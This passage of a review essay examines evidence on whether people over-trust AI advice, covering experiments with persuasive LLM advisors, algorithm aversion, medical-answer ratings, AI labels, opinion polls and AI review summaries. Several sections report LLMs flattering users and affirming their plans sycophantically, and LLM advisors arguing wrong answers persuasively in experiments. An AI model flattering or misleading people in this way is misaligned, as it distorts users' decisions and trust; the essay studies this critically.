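| 2: the one they were least sure of | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: a right answer they were sure of | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: a right answer they were sure of | No | 38% | 48% |

In Experiments 1 and 2, the advisor was right about half the time on the fifth question. In Experiment 3 it was always wrong, because the researchers used the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). So the 67% and 21% are rates of giving up a right answer for a wrong one. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, since those two groups had only 97 people.

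Most of the 67% who switched to the advisor's wrong answer on the fifth question had good reason to. Feedback on the four earlier questions had shown them that they were wrong about two, despite having felt sure of their answers, and that the advisor was right about all four.

The groups without feedback had very little evidence to learn from. However accurate the advisor was, it agreed with two of the participant's first four answers and disagreed with the other two. Jones and colleagues designed it this way because earlier research suggested that people judge an advisor partly by whether it agrees with them. Participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge to judge the advisor either, because half of the confident answers the researchers selected were wrong. Outside the laboratory, people are probably right more often about things they feel sure of, so an advisor that kept contradicting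 them would look more suspicious.

That left participants with only the quality of the arguments to judge by, and they did notice some difference. In Experiment 3, when the advisor disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, participants without feedback accepted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But resisting false arguments did not make them warier of the advisor later. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants may have been sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

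The clearest case of excessive trust is in Experiment 1. After feedback had shown people four times in a row that the advisor was wrong, 61% still switched to its answer on the fifth question. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure people were. Since each question had two possible answers and the advisor had always been wrong, the sensible response was to choose the other answer. These participants followed the advisor even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. However, this group had only 37 students, who earned nothing for being right.

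People also tended to rely on the LLM from the start, then either kept relying on it or lost some trust after seeing it fail. This resembles the pattern Gabriel and colleagues described for older AI systems, in which trust starts high and falls with use. The students may have been right to trust the advisor at first, since most chatbots would not be instructed to mislead them.

### What makes a wrong answer persuasive

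In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues tested how much the conversation mattered by giving some participants only a one-line hint, labelled as coming from an LLM assistant, that stated an answer without reasons. On the fifth question, 17% of these participants switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. When participants received feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed a hint from a source that had always been wrong.

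An AI label alone was therefore enough to make some people abandon a correct answer they felt sure of, but arguments were much more effective. This supports the idea that an LLM's prose persuades people, but it doesn't show that smooth wording is the cause, because a conversation also supplies reasons and lets the advisor respond to objections. The instructions said the hints came from an "experimental" AI assistant, which may have made them seem less reliable.

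Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisors. Participants were American adults recruited online, and everyone who received advice also got feedback. The researchers did not say whether an advisor was a person or an AI. Across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. These figures include questions on which the advisor agreed with the participant from the start. On the fifth question, when the advisor always disagreed, the rates were about 71% and 48%, calculated from the published results.

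A good record also made more difference for the LLM than for human advisors. After four right answers, the LLM persuaded people 90% of the time, compared with 55% if it had been right only half the time. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The human advisors were other participants, not experts. The researchers told them which answer to defend, and about half the time it was one they had not chosen. Even when defending right answers, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the LLM. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". The LLM's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from giving people better reasons to believe it.

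A reputation for superior intelligence probably doesn't explain the LLM's advantage. Nearly everyone who talked to the LLM guessed that it was an AI, but so did about half of those who talked to a person. Among people with a human advisor, those who thought it was an AI and those who thought it was a person switched at similar rates, one group at 51% and the other at 47%. A small effect could have gone unnoticed in a group of 123, and people guessed only afterwards.

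Shaw and Nave offer some evidence that points the other way. In their first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following its wrong advice. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after people had used the chatbot, so following its answers may have influenced the trust they reported. That trust also need not have come from hype.

Jones and colleagues also used an LLM to label persuasive tactics in 3,563 conversations. When the LLM advisor flattered people, the odds that they would accept its answer were about 1.8 times as high, after accounting for its other tactics. The link was stronger when the flattery came in its first message. This fits the worry about sycophancy, but the researchers didn't randomly assign flattery, and an LLM may flatter people who already seem ready to agree. An LLM can also be persuasive without flattering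 people often. On the same questions, GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were harder to persuade. In the first three experiments, the LLM succeeded about four percentage points less often for each standard deviation increase in this trait. People who said they knew more about a subject were no better at resisting. Shaw and Nave also found that people with a higher need for cognition were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Willingness to check an argument may therefore matter more than general familiarity with the subject.

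People who were confident in a right answer were harder to mislead. Jones and colleagues estimate that an LLM would talk 82% of people who were right and 50% confident into the wrong answer, but only 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. Confidence made much less difference when people started with a wrong answer. They estimate that an LLM would persuade 83% of those who were 50% confident to switch to the right answer, and 77% of those who were 90% confident. At low confidence, true and false arguments worked about equally well, which matters because people usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know.

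People in all these studies may have followed the AI simply because it saved effort. Someone earning course credit for answering puzzles has little reason to work through an argument about canoes, however well it is written. Bonuses made people more careful in the film experiments, as we would expect if they had been saving effort. But time pressure did not make people use Shaw and Nave's chatbot more. They opened it on 50% of problems with a 30-second limit and on 54% without one, though opening it also took time.

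None of these experiments varied the AI's fluency while keeping its facts and reasons the same, or varied whether participants were told it was smarter than people. They show that people often follow wrong advice from a fluent AI, but not how much of this is due to its fluency or reputation.

### Doubting, checking and following

The planted errors in the experiments were far more frequent than the errors most users of current chatbots are likely to see on ordinary questions. If a chatbot were wrong on 5% of a person's questions and the person followed 80% of those wrong answers, bad advice would lead to 4 wrong answers in every 100 questions.

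People in ordinary life also have more on their minds than testing a chatbot. A traveller who asks an airline's chatbot about a booking, for example, is trying to sort out the trip. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research relevant to chatbots that organisations provide to their customers, patients, students or staff. A chatbot could seem more reliable because it carries the organisation's name, but the review found little research on this.

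Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an AI answer, checking it, and acting on it, which researchers often treat as the same thing. Someone can doubt an answer and still use it, or check it and miss the error. All 18 studies in their summary examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt.

If people follow wrong AI answers because the prose is fluent or because AI is reputed to have superhuman intelligence, they should be less likely to doubt those answers in the first place. If they follow them because checking takes effort, they may have doubts but not bother to check. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students followed an advisor they rated as unreliable, which fits the second explanation better, although they gave their ratings only at the end.

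Spatharioti and colleagues had people use either an LLM or a conventional search engine to choose between cars. People found the LLM more satisfying to use, even when it led them to less accurate decisions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. A customer could have checked, but had little reason to after getting an answer from the airline.

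Users can also fail to benefit from an AI that performs well on its own. Bean and colleagues asked members of the public to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. Participants who used leading LLMs did worse than the LLMs alone, and no better than participants who used their usual sources of information.

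## Do people take an AI's word over a human expert's or a conventional algorithm's?

There is little direct evidence for the stronger hypothesis that people will follow a conversational AI over a human expert or a conventional algorithm. When people don't know who wrote an answer, they sometimes prefer an AI's to an expert's. But telling them that an AI wrote it usually doesn't increase their trust and sometimes reduces it.

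### Why people give up on an algorithm

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas tend to predict outcomes such as academic performance better than human judges. In a review of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, algorithms beat people by 10% on average. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked why people often choose the human forecaster anyway.

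In their first study, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer. They saw information about real MBA students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful each one had been compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. The researchers randomly assigned people to first make 15 practice predictions and see the results, watch the model make 15, do both, or do neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide their bonus, which was $1 for each of ten predictions that came within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

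People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them more. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same in three further studies. In two of them, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all the studies, 741 people saw results from both the model and a human, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Even those who saw it do better were less likely to choose it than people who had seen none of its results, though in one study that difference could have been due to chance.

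People were more forgiving of their own mistakes than of the model's. In the first study, people who had seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for those who hadn't. Seeing their own results barely changed people's confidence in themselves.

Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest study, people with no experience of the task guessed that the model would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it would get only 6. If claims of superhuman ability create expectations like these, users could lose trust in an AI as soon as they notice a mistake. But unrealistic expectations can't be the whole explanation, because people also expected to get 17 states right themselves, got about 2, and did not abandon their own judgement.

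### Why other people prefer one

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported an apparently opposite result in *Algorithm appreciation*. They had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Some people read that the number came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a very simple algorithm. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to other people.

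The preference also appeared when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg's participants never found out how accurate the algorithm was, whereas Dietvorst's participants preferred the model or were indifferent until they saw it make mistakes, and then turned against it. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is also just people's attachment to their own opinions. When Logg and colleagues had 403 people choose whose estimate would decide their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

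People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's without trusting the algorithm too much. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues gave 671 people advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's guesses. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved their own guesses about halfway towards the single person's and, by the researchers' reckoning, all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's guess and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's.

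Seventy American national security professionals gave less weight to advice of any kind than lay people did. As a result, their forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's when the advice came from an algorithm.

### Who people think is better at the task

People may listen to whichever adviser they think is better at the task. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested this with four kinds of question in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* Participants saw identical advice, described as 80% accurate and labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Afterwards, they said whether they thought an AI or an average person would do better at the task.

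| Task | Who participants expected to do better | Answers changed after "AI" advice | Answers changed after "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | AI | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Recognising a city | AI | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Guessing someone's income level | AI | 47.5% | 41.8% |
| Spotting sarcasm | People | 34.0% | 39.8% |

On each task, people were more likely to change their answer after advice from the source they favoured, but those who used the advice moved about equally far towards it whatever its source. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that beliefs about a source's ability affect whether people use its advice, but not how much they then change their answer.

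However, the link between belief and reliance disappeared when the researchers repeated the painting task and described the advice as 65% accurate, and it seemed to reverse when they described the advice as 95% accurate. People who know how accurate an adviser is may have less need for general ideas about what AI can do. In a smaller test, 37 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion changed about 30% of their answers regardless of whether the advice seemed to come from an AI or a person.

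Medical patients seem to make a similar judgement. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) argued that people prefer a human medical provider to an AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined the data and found this preference only when the two had equally good records. When people knew that the AI performed better, they clearly preferred it.

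In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Jackson Lu, who co-authored a meta-analysis on the subject, says people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and also think the decision doesn't call for personal treatment. The analysis covered more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much the task needed a personal approach, so the ratings may not reflect the participants' own views.

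If people listen to whoever they think is better at a task, as these findings suggest, claims of superhuman intelligence could make them more likely to listen to AI by raising their opinion of it. Whether they then trust it too much depends on whether the claims are true of that task. LLMs may also seem to offer the personal treatment that older algorithms lacked, because they respond to the details a user gives them. This is a conjecture, but it would help explain why someone who dislikes automated medical decisions might still ask a chatbot about a rash.

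### Medical answers from doctors and an LLM

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), later published in the medical journal *NEJM AI*, is the study people most readily take as proof that the public trusts AI as much as doctors. The researchers took 150 real questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, an early LLM, answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, replying "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers put 56% of the AI answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. They showed the public 30 AI answers from each group, along with 30 doctors' answers.

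In the first experiment, 98 people each read ten answers and guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for accurate AI answers and 50% for inaccurate ones, about the same as chance. Their confidence in their guesses averaged close to 4 on a five-point scale, whether they were right or wrong.

In the second, 96 other people rated ten answers each without knowing who had written them. They said whether each answer was valid and gave the other ratings on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

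| Average rating | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (share saying yes) | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. The inaccurate AI answers also scored slightly higher than the doctors' on those three measures, but these differences could have been due to chance, as could the differences in how willing people were to follow the advice. The participants were only imagining what they would do, since none of them was ill or had asked the question.

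The results show that lay readers can't easily recognise a poor medical answer. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 replied that surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed", which sounds reasonable, even cautious, to someone who doesn't know the cause.

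But the "inaccurate" group could include an answer that three physicians had rated "maybe" and the fourth "yes". These physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which seems to have affected their ratings. When three of them also rated the doctors' answers, they scored the AI much lower for accuracy, while six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. Lay people who rated the AI about as highly as the doctors were therefore not far from expert opinion, at least for the AI answers as a whole.

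The doctors' answers may not have been the best they could give. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) points out that doctors on such forums tend to answer voluntarily, and probably try to be useful rather than thorough. Some replies were hasty. One, about taping fingers for American football, misspelled "circulation" and "if" and left a bracket open. The AI's and doctors' answers were similar in length and scored similarly on a standard readability formula, but that formula counts only words, sentences and syllables. Readers found the AI's answers easier to understand, so the smoother writing may have helped.

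### The text and the name on it

Nobody told the people in the second experiment that AI was involved, so they could not have been deferring to it. The researchers had them imagine asking their doctor the question, so if they were deferring to anyone, it was probably to a doctor. When the source is hidden, a preference for AI answers shows how appealing the text is. Deferring to AI would mean giving the same text more weight because an AI produced it.

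These two effects can work against each other. Suppose readers rate AI-written answers 0.4 points higher than doctors' answers when both carry the same label, but rate any answer 0.3 points lower when it is labeled "AI" instead of "doctor". The AI's advantage would be 0.4 points in a blind test but only 0.1 in ordinary use, where people know who wrote each answer. That remaining advantage would come entirely from the writing and content, because the AI's reputation would lower its ratings.

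In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly assigned 100 people to be told that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor with AI assistance. The labels made little difference to most ratings. But people trusted accurate AI answers more when they were told that a doctor had written them than when they were told that an AI had. The "doctor" label didn't detectably raise trust in the inaccurate answers.

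*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test with 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message arguing for one of four policy positions, such as paying salaries to college athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected factual errors. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

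On average, people's support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale after they read the message. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human-expert label (95% interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger). The difference between the AI label and no label was only 0.11 points. The labels also made no clear difference to how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, 92% of readers believed the label. Older people, however, found the message less persuasive with the AI label than with the human-expert label.

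This is good evidence that calling an AI an expert adds little to the effect of its arguments, and it is also evidence that calling the source human adds little. Messages persuaded people about as much when they seemed to come from an AI expert as when they seemed to come from a human one, which some would find worrying. But Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which few people have strong views, and GPT-4o's messages relied on evidence and logic that readers could judge for themselves. A label might matter more for a claim about a drug dose made without supporting arguments, because readers could judge it only by its source.

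Other studies of labels have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one experiment in which people considered a source less competent after learning that it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. In another, people found arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label, especially if the alternative was a human expert. People also disliked vaccine messages more if they seemed to come from an AI instead of a health authority. The survey uses the word "superhuman" for a study in which people were more willing to act on an LLM's legal advice than on lawyers', but those participants didn't know the source, so this result too reflects the text rather than the label.

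### When people trust an AI more but act the same

People using a chatbot usually know what it is and can talk with it, unlike the readers in most label studies. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) recreated these conditions in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Their final sample of 572 included people deciding how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. The researchers truthfully told everyone which kind of advisor they would have and promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money.

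People rated the LLM as much more trustworthy than the human advisors, by 0.92 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen rating of the LLM would be higher than one of a human about 74% of the time. They also rated the LLM as more rational and its advice as more convincing, by similar amounts. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the LLM, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily have been due to chance.

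The experiment can't quite show that people trusted the LLM without deferring to it, because the LLM and the human advisors recommended almost the same thing. When they suggested an amount to donate, the LLM's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' averaged £35.90. If everyone had obeyed the LLM and half had ignored the human, average donations might still have been close. An experiment can measure deference only if the advisors disagree with the participant or with each other, as they did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where an LLM changed more people's answers than lay advisors did.

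When the researchers asked the LLM to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversation, it adapted to what people already wanted. It explicitly or implicitly affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and never openly challenged them. People also rated advisors that agreed with them as less manipulative. So sycophancy may raise trust while limiting how much an AI changes people's decisions, since an advisor that endorses your plan gives you no reason to change it. It could still do harm by making a bad plan seem good, which average donations wouldn't show.

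The trust ratings don't show a preference for AI over experts either. The human advisors were other participants, with no special knowledge of charities or of giving advice. They wrote 64.5 words per conversation on average, while the LLM wrote 525, and the LLM was far more likely to share facts and explain its recommendations. People can reasonably give a higher rating to an advisor who does more work, and a charity analyst might have scored much better than these participants did. Because there is no correct amount to give to charity, the experiment also can't show whether anyone trusted their advisor too much.

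Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed they were talking to one. The results were much the same when Maier and colleagues looked only at those who did, so doubts about who was giving the advice probably don't explain why people rated the LLM higher.

### Persuasion by LLMs and people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared LLMs with human persuaders. The average difference was close to zero, at 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the LLMs (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). If people generally gave more weight to AI, we might expect the LLMs to have been more persuasive.

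That average combines quite different results, and chance would explain only about a quarter of the variation between them. An analysis of several factors at once suggested that LLMs might do better in a conversation than in a single message. But the analysis used five variables to explain only 12 estimates, and it also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 ones. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting chance patterns in the data.

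The meta-analysis is also a poor guide to current systems, because its search ended in May 2025 and the newest model it covered was Claude Sonnet 3.7. It also measured persuasion, which is not the same as deference. The LLMs and the people in these studies wrote different messages, so an LLM with better arguments but less authority could be as persuasive as a person with worse arguments but more authority. To separate the effect of arguments from the effect of authority, researchers would need to vary who readers are told wrote each message, as well as who actually wrote it.

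The most direct test of whether people take an AI's word over an expert's would show them a chatbot and a qualified expert who disagree on a question with a known answer. None of the experiments described here did this. The closest evidence suggests that people would listen to whichever they thought was better at the task, and that a well-written answer could help an AI seem better than it was.

### Chatbots and conventional algorithms

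The experiments here don't test whether people will follow a conversational AI over a conventional algorithm such as a forecast or risk score. Most of them compare a machine with a person. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers were, on average, mildly averse to AI (by 0.21 standard deviations). The aversion varied with the subject and with what researchers called the AI. People might well respond differently to a "chatbot" and a "statistical model", then, but the study doesn't show which they would follow when the two conflict.

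There are reasons to expect people to trust a chatbot more than a conventional algorithm. Unlike a risk score, a chatbot can explain its answer and reply to objections, and Jones and colleagues found that a bare hint changed far fewer minds than a conversation. A chatbot's mistakes may also be harder to see. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in a model after seeing its predictions miss by a definite amount, but a paragraph of advice can be partly right, and the user may never learn how things turned out. The participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. If a chatbot apologises and corrects itself, users might believe that it learns from mistakes too, whether or not it does.

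However, Logg's participants gave extra weight to a bare number when they thought an algorithm had produced it. People may see a purpose-built formula as more objective than a chatbot, especially if they have noticed made-up facts in a chatbot's answers.

A good test would use cases with known outcomes, such as whether past borrowers repaid their loans. Participants would make a first prediction, see one from a risk score and one from a chatbot, and then make a final prediction for money. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, both advisers are right on 55, only the risk score is right on 25, only the chatbot is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. The risk score would be right on 80 cases in total, and the chatbot on 65. If participants knew these totals and still sided with the chatbot in most of the 35 disagreements, they would be trusting it too much.

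To find out why, the researchers would have to vary one thing at a time. They could present the same prediction as a bare number, with reasons in clumsy prose, or with the same reasons in smooth prose. Separately, they could vary whether participants were told the prediction came from a statistical model or a chatbot, and whether they had read that the chatbot outperforms human experts. Fluency would have an effect if participants followed more of the chatbot's wrong predictions when the prose was smooth than when it was clumsy, and reputation would have one if they followed more after reading the claim about experts, with the wording unchanged. The researchers could also show some participants each adviser's past mistakes to test whether people give up on a chatbot as quickly as Dietvorst's participants gave up on a formula.

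## If surveys show distrust of AI, is there excessive trust outside the laboratory?

Most Americans tell pollsters that they don't trust AI much, yet many of them use it to look things up and some act on its advice. Court records contain clear cases of excessive trust, such as lawyers who filed citations that a chatbot had invented. But neither the polls nor the cases show how common such trust is.

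### The polls against the hypothesis

Americans report little trust in AI, although they have had chatbots since 2022 and hear a great deal of publicity for them. Their trust should be high if fluent answers and claims of superhuman intelligence made people trust AI too much. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 American adults in March 2026, only 3% said they could trust information generated by AI almost all of the time, 18% said most of the time, 49% said only some of the time, and 27% said hardly ever. These answers had barely changed since April 2025, even though the share of people who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%.

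Most people don't seem willing to rely on AI alone, even when told to assume it is more accurate than a human. Quinnipiac asked what people would want if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Just 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on the human alone, and 81% wanted both.

People are also worried about AI. In June 2026, 52% of American adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI's growing use in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. In a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published in October 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* compared five surveys in November 2026 and found more negative than positive views in all five. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's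 *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% expected a negative one.

Americans are gloomier about AI than people in many other countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that 35% of Americans think AI's impact on society today is negative, 10% think it is positive, and most see a mixture. In a 32-country survey, Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Those questions were about feelings, so they don't show whether people in more excited countries believe more of what a chatbot tells them.

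A sceptic could reasonably conclude that laboratory experiments exaggerate how much people trust AI. On this view, students with nothing at stake may follow a chatbot's answer to a riddle, but the public has remained wary even after hearing the hype and trying chatbots.

### Fear, trust in companies and belief in an answer

Fear of AI, trust in the companies that make it and belief in a particular answer are separate attitudes, so distrust in surveys does not rule out excessive trust outside the laboratory. A nurse might worry that AI will put her out of work, distrust its makers, and still believe what a chatbot tells her about when her tax return is due.

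Most of the polls measure fear of AI or trust in companies. In a poll by Bentley University and Gallup, reported by the news site Semafor, 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and nearly four in ten think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Gallup (2026) says attitudes cooled after two years of improvement, most sharply among young adults. But in the Quinnipiac poll, 26% of the youngest generation trusted AI information at least most of the time, compared with 15% of baby boomers, even though the young were the most pessimistic about jobs.

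Worry hasn't stopped people from using AI. Pew Research Center's measure of concern reached 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. But NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who used AI daily for personal activities rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. By February 2026, about a quarter of adults used chatbots every day, according to Pew.

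Quinnipiac's question about trusting AI information comes closest to measuring belief in AI's answers, and the puzzle is that many people use AI for research without trusting it much. About 51% of Americans had used AI for research, but only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time, and 4% gave no opinion. Even if everyone in those last two groups had used AI for research, another 26% of Americans had used it while trusting it only some of the time or less. That is at least about half of the people who use AI for research.

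People who distrust AI may check what it tells them, or use it only where a mistake wouldn't matter. But they may trust the answer in front of them more than they trust AI in general. Someone who thinks AI is right half the time should doubt half of its answers. If each answer looks fine, though, they could accept nine out of ten and still tell a pollster that AI is unreliable. People may also say they trust an AI without following it more, as with the charity donations in the experiment by Maier and colleagues.

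Low trust in a poll also doesn't mean that AI has an especially bad reputation. AP-NORC (2026) reported in September that 16% of Americans had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in the federal government's information about health care, down from 26% in 2024. The two questions are worded too differently to rank AI against the government, but a person who distrusts most sources still has to get answers from somewhere. Nikolova and Angrisani's survey experiment did compare AI with other science, but it asked about news of advances, not about answers.

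The answers to the question about medical scans don't show much distrust either. Wanting both an AI and a human is sensible if each catches some of the other's mistakes. To learn whom people defer to, Quinnipiac would have had to ask what they would do if the two disagreed.

### Shoppers who read AI summaries

People can also act on an AI's mistake without deciding to trust the AI. Shopping sites now use LLMs to summarise customer reviews, and *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the summary gets the review wrong. The researchers had 70 people read about products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Some texts were original reviews that were neutral or negative. Others were LLM summaries that wrongly made such reviews positive. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a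 summary and 52% after reading an original. In a reply to the paper's reviewers, Alessa and colleagues added that the summaries raised the price people would pay by 4.5%.

UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, opens by saying that customers are "32% more likely to buy" after reading a chatbot's summary. The difference is about 32 percentage points, so in relative terms people were about 60% more likely to buy. More importantly, the figure applies only to summaries with this particular error, because the researchers chose summaries that contained it.

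Such summaries were rare. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, reports how four LLMs changed the tone of 1,000 reviews of electronics. Each model turned a neutral or negative review positive in about 4% of cases. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which happened in 6% to 7% of cases for three of the models and 21% for the fourth. If those models are typical, AI summaries might make people slightly less keen to buy overall. Another LLM judged the tone of each text, and in a check on 500 reviews its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time, so some of the changes may be labeling errors.

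The experiment shows that a mistake in a summary can reach the buyer uncorrected. It is less clear whether this has anything to do with trust in AI, because nobody in the study read an equally misleading summary written by a person. One of the paper's reviewers complained that it didn't compare LLMs with human summarisers, and Alessa and colleagues agreed that they couldn't say whether LLMs were better or worse. They argued that the practical question is whether the errors are acceptable, since no company could pay people to summarise reviews on that scale.

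Convenience is enough to explain the result, without fluency or reputation. People read a summary so they don't have to read the review, but only the review would show them that the summary is wrong. Anthropic's finding that users question polished AI output less often could also apply, although a shopper who sees only "great sound, comfortable fit" has nothing to question.

### The 60% figure and chatbots as fact-checkers

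Many readers will have seen the shopping study reported with a 60% hallucination rate. That figure comes from a separate test in which LLMs judged whether news stories were true. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* mistakenly reported it as how often the AI hallucinated when people asked it about the products, which would make the shoppers look very gullible.

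The researchers collected descriptions of 2,801 political news stories from after April 2025, later than any of the models' training data. They made a false version of each description by negating it, then asked three small LLMs to judge both versions. The table gives the results when the models received no special instructions.

| Model | True stories judged true | False versions judged false | Both judged correctly |
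|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 42% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 72% | 15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 9% | 98% | 8% |

On average, the three small models accepted 39.67% of the true news stories and rejected 60.33%, which is exactly the published "hallucination" rate. That rate therefore appears to measure how often the models wrongly called true stories false, not how much of their own writing was invented.

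The models were still very poor fact-checkers. Random guessing would judge both versions of a story correctly 25% of the time, and all three models did worse. Phi-3-mini labeled nearly every story false, so it scored very well on false stories and very badly on true ones. The models' lack of recent news explains little of this, because they also rejected an average of 55% of true stories from 2016 to 2020.

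People do ask chatbots to settle what is true, though they use larger models that can search the web. On the social network X, users can tag the chatbot Grok under a post to ask whether the post is right, and everyone reading the thread sees the reply. Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied about 1.7 million fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, in 2025. On 100 posts that professional fact-checkers had also rated, Grok agreed with them about 55% of the time and Perplexity about 58%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time.

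That last figure means the chatbots were not wrong on the other 45% or so. Professionals can reasonably disagree about ratings such as "misleading" and "mostly false", and Grok came within about ten points of the rate at which they agree. A user who would otherwise believe the original post, or a stranger's angry reply to it, may well do better by asking Grok, but would be trusting it too much if they treated its answer as final.

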